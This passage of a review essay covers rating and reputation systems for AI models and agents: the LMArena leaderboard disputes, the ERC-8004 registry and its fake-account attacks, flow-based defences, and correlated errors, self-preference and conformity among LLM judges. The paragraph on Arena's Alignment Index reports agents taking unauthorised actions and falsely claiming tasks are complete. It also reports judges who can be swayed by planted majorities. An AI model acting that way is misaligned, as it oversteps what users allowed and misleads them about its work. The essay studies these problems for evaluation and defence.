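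LMArena, as the operator was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a company that can publish either score will choose the higher one, even if it is higher only by luck. LMArena's stronger point is that the boost from luck shrinks as new votes arrive after the release. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero with more votes. Eleven points is still a large boost among the top ten models, which were within 15 points of one another in September 2026.

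Singh and colleagues' estimate of the boost is unreliable. They put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, although testing more versions should increase the boost. As LMArena pointed out, the simulation behind these figures also depends on an assumed spread of quality among the versions.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. LMArena said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. But it promised that future rules would state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the old ones had not made this clear. Both sides had something at stake, since most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

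### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from each contest what people ask, and may learn which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings Singh's total to 38.6%.

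Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training versions of it on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model for the kind of questions people ask on Arena, but the gain among real voters could be smaller.

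Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted one, a public list of the models it retires. In 2025, the researchers counted 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing, while the official list had only 47. Arena has not adopted a fixed limit on private versions or a requirement to publish all their scores. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a company may still test several versions and withdraw any of them before release, but nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins.

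A model tested before release now carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck, but not for the advantage of picking the version that voters like best. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

That last rule addresses a problem with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the version the public could download to the Arena.

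### Honest votes won by style

People who cast false votes disregard the quality of the answers. But a person who honestly prefers a long, neatly formatted answer has followed the rules, even if the shorter one was more accurate. Logins and fraud detection don't address these honest votes, so Arena tries to correct for them in the scoring.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the statistical model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, because the same 20 tokens matter more in a short answer. The statistical model then estimates how much each feature sways voters and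 scores the AI models as if their answers had been alike in all four.

Length had a far larger effect than formatting. With both taken into account, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The correction can remove too much, as its designers acknowledge. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the method could treat part of its quality as style. It can also miss a flattering or overconfident tone, which a count of headings does not measure. The designers proposed randomised trials to separate these effects. A trial could, for instance, show voters the same answer at two lengths.

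Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases among honest voters. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models made by the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena now adjusts its scores for both biases.

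### How Arena works in late 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and Arena's sales of detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies had reached $100 million a year. Some developers therefore pay the company that ranks their models. These payments need not affect the scores, and Arena has published its scoring code, but outsiders can run the code only on the fraction of votes that Arena releases.

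Arena also now measures more than human preference. Arena's *Product Changelog* records a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026 and, later that month, one produced by AI models trained to predict users' votes. If those models learned from votes won by style, they may reward the same style.

Arena launched a separate ranking for agents in June, based on what happens while people use them, such as whether a user downloads the finished file or has to ask again. These measures have been difficult to design. One originally recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed that measure in September to assess every turn of the conversation.

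In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false claims that a task is complete, and choices that an agent wrongly attributes to the user. Users can't report unauthorised actions they haven't noticed. Since November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, AI judges from several companies have therefore read each sampled session in full, and Arena records a failure when a majority of them agree. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled, and the agent schedules it. The change generally raised failure rates but left the order of the models broadly the same.

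## ERC-8004: an open registry where any account may rate an agent

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents. Unlike Arena, it has no operator who can block suspicious accounts and discard their votes. Its records are stored on blockchains, which are public ledgers copied across many computers. Anyone can add a permanent entry for a small fee. An account is a pair of cryptographic keys that a computer can generate instantly, so one party can have as many accounts as it wants.

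De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and hire one another without prior trust. The system opened on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on 29 January 2026, and about four days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

### Three registries, one of them missing

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links that number to a file that should list the agent's name, what it does and where to reach its services. The owner can sell the entry, and the agent's ratings go with it. A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum thread objected that the buyer of a trading agent with a perfect score might still lose money, because markets change and the same software can behave differently on another machine.

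The reputation registry lets an account post a number about any agent, with up to two labels for what the number measures. The software blocks ratings only from the agent's owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage it. Raters can attach evidence of a payment or a completed task, but don't have to. They can withdraw a rating, which stays visible but no longer counts.

An agent's owner cannot appeal a rating. Anyone can reply to it, but only the rater can withdraw it. By May 2026, owners had replied to ratings of 8.5% of the agents on Base and almost none on the other two chains.

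The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely, or it might supply a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran. The designers thought customer ratings were enough for ordering a pizza but wanted stronger checks for tasks like medical diagnosis. No validation registry was running on any of the three chains by mid-May 2026, and Base's own documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists only the other two registries.

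Earlier drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* had two safeguards that the live version lacks. An agent had to authorise each customer's feedback when it accepted a job, and a later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100. One forum participant wanted to drop the authorisation, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping false accounts. The criticism was fair, since an operator could authorise its own accounts and leave out customers likely to complain. But authorisation would have stopped a streamer's followers from rating an agent that had never worked for them.

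### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
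| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 entries were placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but tens of thousands used the same one-line description of a trading agent. The 3–15% with a declared service may overstate the share of working agents, because an owner can declare a service that doesn't work. The number of entries has kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October.

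Many ratings went to these empty entries. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, so a customer relying on the registry could not have learned what those 11,800 agents did or how to reach them.

Scores for the same agent were also essentially unrelated across chains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.05. Different customers may have wanted different things, but if both sets measured the agents' quality, they should have been at least somewhat correlated.

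Part of the trouble is that the numbers share no common scale or unit. Some raters used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Numbers labeled "revenues" were dollar amounts, as high as $4,971. Averaging all of an agent's numbers can therefore combine a star rating with its income.

### Whether the raters were ever customers

To find out whether raters had used the agents they rated, Xiong and colleagues first looked for a payment or task reference in the files attached to ratings. They found one in at most 1.3% of ratings on any chain. They then looked for any payment of the kind x402 uses, made to anyone during the study, by raters on Base, and found that only 6.2% of these raters had made one. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but the two results make it unlikely that most raters were paying customers.

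When a rating cites a payment, the registry doesn't check it. A proper check would confirm that the rater had paid the rated agent's registered account before giving the rating, but this is difficult in practice. On Base, 669 ratings cited a real payment, but in 668 cases the money had gone to one escrow account that holds funds for many sellers. The escrow then pays sellers at addresses that differ from those in the identity registry, so these payments could not be tied to the rated agents.

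A verified payment would not prove that the customer was independent, because an operator can pay itself, as happens on x402. Requiring payment would stop outsiders from joining a mass attack for almost nothing, but it would do much less to stop operators from giving their own agents good ratings.

### How the study flagged coordinated raters

A new blockchain account usually needs a little currency to pay its first fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's account back to its first source of funds. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They flagged raters who shared a source, including across blockchains, but ignored sources that were programs instead of ordinary accounts.

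This method can mistake honest customers for a ring. Suppose a platform opens accounts for 200 customers and puts five cents in each to cover fees. If 40 of them rate the same translation agent, their ratings look like the work of one party. Platforms do act for many users at once. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can also share a first source of funds. Ignoring sources that are programs does not solve this, because exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts.

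Another reason for caution is that the method flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base that cited payments, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Most of the cited payments were real, so roughly 600 flagged ratings referred to money that had changed hands. The raters may have paid their own agents or copied other people's payment references, but some may have been real customers of one marketplace.

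The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of coordination than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of these gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then did nothing more. Because the method did not count programs as funders, it could have missed these accounts.

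Coordinated raters were not always trying to promote agents. Among agents that also had a few unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, where the flagged raters had been inflating them, but raised scores by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. A score of 70 repeated thousands of times looks more like an automated testing service, or activity for its own sake, than a campaign for particular agents.

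The signs of targeting are clearest on Ethereum. Flagged raters there had rated 81% of the rated agents with a working file and a declared service, which are the agents a customer might hire, but only 9% of those with no file link. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on an inflated score.

### How one rating can ruin an average

The registry's built-in summary averages an agent's ratings, and the live version accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Suppose an agent has five ratings: 90, 92, 94, 95 and 99. They add up to 470, so the mean is 94, which is also the median, or middle value. If a hostile account then posts −470, the six ratings add up to zero and the mean falls to 0, while the median falls only to 93.

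To move the mean of n ratings from m to any target t, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1) × t − n × m

Adding honest ratings doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can choose a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the mean to zero.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 blocks this attack, but an attacker can still raise an agent's mean more slowly by adding scores of 100. Most agents had so few ratings that a typical agent on each chain needed only one such score to bring its mean to 90. The median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

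A median is harder to move, but six false ratings of 0 would outnumber the five honest ones and bring the median to 0 as well. On Base, the six ratings would cost about 1.6 cents, plus a little to fund any extra accounts.

### The designers' reply and the proposed repairs

In Ethereum's draft, the designers warned that false accounts could inflate an agent's reputation, and they never presented the mean of all ratings as a trustworthy score. They described the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. Outside services were supposed to judge the raters. In the live version, anyone requesting a summary must list which raters to include. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, compares the result to "a shared event rail" on which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can build their own trust models.

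This division of labour is reasonable, since an insurer and someone making a one-cent purchase may need different scores. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge raters had yet to emerge. Existing tools solve easier problems. Quicknode's registry explorer, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100 with approved labels, which excludes the −470 but not a false 100.

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the standard's proposers and took their comments into account. They recommend six changes:

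- hide agents without a working file from search results, and give them no reputation;
- fix a unit and range for each label, with one standard label for overall quality;
- replace the mean with a median or similar measure, and limit each rater's influence (one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times);
- require every rating to refer to a payment or task that the software can verify;
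- make influential ratings more expensive, for instance through a deposit that the rater loses if a dispute goes against them;
- treat all accounts with the same funder or verified identity as one rater.

Nobody has tested these changes together on the registry. The first three look easy to make and would remove the crudest abuses. Deposits are harder to justify for small jobs, since few customers would risk one to review a purchase that cost a cent. Someone would also have to decide disputes, which is work the registry now avoids by having no appeals. The last change would count the platform's 40 honest customers as one reviewer.

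### Why a universal score cannot keep out false accounts

A mathematical result limits what any of these repairs can achieve. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that calculate scores from a network of accounts and their links. They call a rule symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the accounts' names. They showed that no symmetric rule can resist false accounts, except for useless rules such as one that gives every account the same score.

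Suppose an attacker copies the entire network, giving every agent a false twin and every rater a twin that gives the same scores to the false agents. A symmetric rule would score the best agent and its twin equally, so the attacker would own an agent tied for first place. At the median fee, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering and funding the accounts, though a real attacker would seldom need to copy so much.

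Means, medians and counts of customers are all symmetric, so better averaging can make an attack harder but cannot rule one out. The theorem therefore supports the designers' decision not to publish one official score.

A rule can avoid the problem by measuring from a starting point that the attacker cannot replace, such as the buyer's own account. An attacker can make a twin of the buyer, but the real buyer will still start from its own account. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from such a starting point resist false accounts. The drawback is that an agent no longer has a single reputation, because two buyers can correctly see different scores for it.

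### A maximum-flow score with five accounts

Ramji and colleagues proposed Anduin as a remedy for fake customers on x402. It applies this idea to payments instead of reviews. Suppose there are five accounts: a buyer, a dictionary service it already uses, a translator it has never tried, and two other customers, Ana and Ben. The buyer has paid the dictionary service $4. Ana has paid the dictionary service and the translator $8 each, and Ben has paid them $1 each.

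Trust flows from the buyer to the dictionary service, then to Ana and Ben, and from them to the translator. No link can carry more than the money paid along it. The translator's score is the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can reach it at once within those limits. Ana's links could carry $8 and Ben's $1, but both routes begin with the buyer's $4 link, so the score is 4.

That limit makes the strict score very safe but often unhelpful, because every provider with enough customers gets the same score of 4. Ramji and colleagues tried two looser versions. One gives Ana and Ben their own copies of the $4 link, so Ana can carry $4 and Ben $1, for a score of 5. The other combines the two copies into an $8 link that both can share, raising the score to 8.

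Now suppose the translator is worthless and no real customer has paid it. Its operator opens 1,000 accounts, and each pays the translator $8. The operator gets all this money back, but the score stays at zero because none of the accounts has a link to the dictionary service. If each account also pays the dictionary service one cent, the operator loses $10 and the score rises to 4 in the strict version and 10 in the other two.

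All trust reaching the false accounts must pass through their payments to the dictionary service. Those payments total $10, so the flow cannot exceed $10 whether the operator has 1,000 accounts or a million. Ramji and colleagues proved the same limit for all three versions.

Others had used maximum flow against false accounts before. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) used it to limit an attacker's false votes to the number of trust links between real users and the attacker's accounts. Post, Shah and Mislove later used it in Bazaar, which calculates reputations in online marketplaces from past successful transactions.

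### How well Anduin works

Ramji and colleagues, working at the payments company Circle, tested the scores on 90 days of x402 payments ending in June 2026. For each of 813 buyers who tried a new provider in the following month, they checked whether each method had ranked that provider first. The version with the shared link did so for 22.8% of buyers. Ranking providers by how many similar customers had paid them was right for 23.2%, and ranking by total number of customers was right for only 3.7%. The strict version was right for 4.8%, largely because it produced ties for 78% of the buyers.

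The shared-link version is therefore about as accurate as counting similar customers but much harder to cheat. Reaching first place for all 813 buyers costs an attacker $8,259 under the shared-link version, compared with $358 under the count. The difference is smaller for a place in the top 25, which costs $554 instead of $50.

An attacker can also target a single large buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in the 90 days, and reaching first place for that buyer costs $291. Capturing 3% of a similar amount in future spending would more than cover that cost, so this protection makes false accounts expensive but not always unprofitable.

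The test also counts a payment the same whether the buyer was delighted or cheated, so it measures what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well. In 51% of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer paid only once and may have disliked the service. Counting the separate days on which a buyer paid would give more weight to returning buyers. This improved the share of correct first places to 25.5%, and it would also force an attacker to spread payments over several days.

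The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider. A translator that works well for a month and then starts cheating keeps the trust it gained from early customers, and payments from the people it cheats can increase that trust. Unlike a forum, Anduin has no downvotes, which protects honest providers from mass down-rating but leaves cheated customers with no way to warn others.

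Many buyers would get little from the system at first. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days. A buyer with no payment history has no starting point and sees no scores. If several agents share one account, their purchases are combined, so a translation agent may get recommendations based on what another agent bought.

### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve adds a way to complain. It decides whether a payment may go ahead, rather than ranking providers, using a network in which each link represents a limited amount of trust. A $5 payment reserves $5 of trust along its route. That trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or neutral, but is permanently lost if the buyer complains.

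In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, honest agents have only two links to an attacker's accounts, each worth $10. Honest buyers can then never have more than $20 at risk with the attacker, however many accounts it creates. In tests with up to 10,000 false accounts, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

Complaints make a new attack possible, in which an attacker buys from honest agents and complains falsely to use up the trust between them. AgentValve makes attackers pay for this, because they gain trust links into the honest part of the network only by buying from honest providers and giving good feedback. If a route can have at most four links, each dollar they spend this way can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

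Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, which is far too much for a typical x402 purchase of one cent but perhaps acceptable for a job worth $50. The system also needs an initial set of trusted accounts, from which a new provider buys its first link. Whoever chooses those accounts strongly influences which honest newcomers can get in, and the limit on losses depends on choosing them well.

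## AI agents as raters: shared errors, imitation and hidden votes

Defences against false accounts try to ensure that each rating comes from a separate party, but separate operators may all run their agents on the same few language models. If those models all miss the same mistranslation, the average rating can be wrong even when every rating is honest.

The case for asking a crowd is based on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each rater judges correctly 70% of the time and the raters make mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 101 almost always. But if all 101 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

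Most crowds fall between these extremes. Their effective number of raters, meaning the number of fully independent raters who would give equally precise information, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rating has variance σ², the average of n independent ratings has variance σ²/n, and correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

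With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent raters is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding 900 more raters barely changes it, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the original 100 would be equivalent to about nine independent raters.

How correlated the raters' errors are depends on what they are judging. Sixty customers of a translation agent each receive a different translation, so each rating adds some new evidence even if the same model produced all the ratings. Their errors are probably less correlated than in the experiments below, where all the models judge the same items. But if the model never notices a certain kind of mistake, none of the 60 ratings would report it.

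### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent raters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy were predicted to reach 94%.

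All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced their effective number slightly, to 1.94.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters. This comparison favours people because it measures their errors against the majority of their own group. The estimate also assumes people answer separately, so it leaves out any copying among them. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

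Larger studies have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent raters would also agree more than 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily make a more independent crowd.

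*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models can outvote a better one even when their errors are independent, so the majority's low score is weaker evidence of shared errors than the 87% agreement on wrong answers.

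Models' forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figures come from earlier research, and events that surprise everyone can raise the correlation in any group, so the gap between people and models is only a rough estimate.

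### Whether using different models helps

An obvious remedy is to require raters from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve less than expected. If two raters accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

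Making raters more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them more varied. If two raters each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while leaving it at 0.36 and cutting each rater's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 openly available models to detect signs that a model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli also found little benefit from variety. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each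 combined models from different developers.

A reputation system can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask two raters whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both raters accept both claims, they share at least one error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

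Correlations between pairs of raters can also understate how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, about two and a half times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. No voting rule can recover an answer that no rater gave. On 130 graduate-level science questions, by contrast, at least one model was always right. A system therefore needs to test its raters together on the kind of work they will judge.

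### How far AI judges favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was two places.

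On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which rankings were most accurate. But the eight models cannot all have been right about their own answers, because moving one answer up a ranking moves another down.

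Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model may write in the style it judges best, and so approve of that style without recognising it as its own.

This matters when many agents run on one model. The ERC-8004 registry blocks owners from rating their own agents, but it would accept a rating from an unrelated owner's agent built on the same model. Two translation agents with different operators could then favour each other's work without colluding.

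Related models also favour each other. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains part of it.

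Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

The order of the answers was a larger problem in the same data. The judges chose whichever answer came first 78% of the time, and in 55% of cases they changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order. A reputation system can reduce this error by asking for each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

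Self-preference can come from labels as well as style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that contained no telltale writing style. The models showed no self-preference when the sets had no labels, but they raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Real model names had no such effect in Ansari and colleagues' test, perhaps because a name is a weaker cue than telling a model directly that the work is its own.

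### Following a visible majority

Raters with independent opinions can lose that independence when they see earlier votes. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested the same pressure on 23 open models. When everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual recall questions with no options listed.

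Newer commercial models also conform, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them to fill the gap in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. They then told each model that other participants had all chosen a word it had picked less often.

When the models already produced the word some of the time unprompted, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Most of the rise came with the first five participants. The models almost never adopted a word with a very different meaning. Several words could reasonably fill each gap, so many of these changes weren't errors. Ratings often involve similarly close decisions, such as whether a job deserves three stars or four, and five planted ratings might be enough to influence later ones.

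Who makes up the majority also matters. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when the participants had no group labels, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect. Asking the models to reason first halved the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between groups.

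One correct dissenter did not reliably help. The rate rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from another. An attacker who can choose its accounts' labels could exploit this by labeling them as the same kind of agent as the target.

A single rater can create the appearance of agreement. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer that the prompt merely repeated swayed models 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one attributed to a named speaker. An agent that finds the same false review on five websites may treat it as strong evidence, even if all five copied it from one source.

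Cutting off all contact between raters would also prevent some useful corrections. *Physics of Agents* (2026) found that when groups of agents exchanged messages about factual questions, the majority answer changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The study of 23 models also measured how often a model accepts a correction after making a mistake, and found that methods for resisting bad influence made models reject good corrections too. A system could instead let raters exchange evidence but hide their votes. This would not remove all influence, because an argument usually reveals which side its author is on.

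### Voting on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows how agents vote when left largely to themselves. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write posts and comments, vote them up or down, and accumulate a score called karma. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days in *Form Without Function*.

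Agents wrote far more than they rated. More than 97% of comments received no upvotes, and 54% of posts received none. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts (19,340, against 3.16 million upvotes), compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. Customers relying on such scores would struggle to tell a bad agent from an unrated one.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research in which the top tenth of posts received 96.6% of all upvotes. An agent's karma was almost unrelated to how active it was (correlation 0.05), and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts.

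Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook do not measure quality. Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A post's length and links barely predicted its upvotes, but a short post can be excellent. The number of comments was a better predictor (correlation 0.32), probably because upvoted posts were more visible and drew more comments. A stronger test would have independent readers judge a sample of posts without seeing the votes.

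Turnout was low because agents on the most common software worked from a checklist that did not include voting. They fetched it from Moltbook every 30 minutes or so. Its steps included reading posts and considering whether to comment, but the advice to upvote good posts was elsewhere, and agents mostly ignored it until the platform added it to the checklist. A platform can therefore get more votes by changing a line of instructions, but the change will affect thousands of agents in the same way at the same moment.

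Votes can influence agents even if they are a poor measure of quality. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes. These agents may have been growing more active anyway, but if the votes caused the change, anyone who controls many voters could influence what other agents write.

Such control would be easy to acquire. Agents can join by proving they hold a software key, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. The security researchers' figure of more than 1.5 million agents for about 17,000 identified owners includes every registered agent. Many may be inactive, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had written a post.

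Giving each owner one vote would remove the advantage of running many agents, but the agents would still share errors. If the 17,000 owners' agents had the same error correlation as Kohli's nine judges, together they would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent raters. The true figure could be higher, because agents with different instructions and experience may make different mistakes.

### Reputation scores in the Deliberative Curation simulation

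In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designed a voting system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents propose entries, and other agents discuss them and vote on whether to accept them. Reviewers with better records have more influence, and nobody sees the votes until all are in. Johnson also wrote *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus*, the review of which platform defences would transfer to AI.

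Each reviewer's influence combines two scores. The Beta method measures the reviewer's own record as

a / (a + b)

where a and b both start at 1. The system adds one to a when the reviewer's vote matches the final decision and one to b when it doesn't. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and a reviewer with eight matches and two mismatches has 9/12, or 0.75. Older votes gradually count for less, so a reviewer who returns after a long absence keeps the same score but can gain or lose reputation faster.

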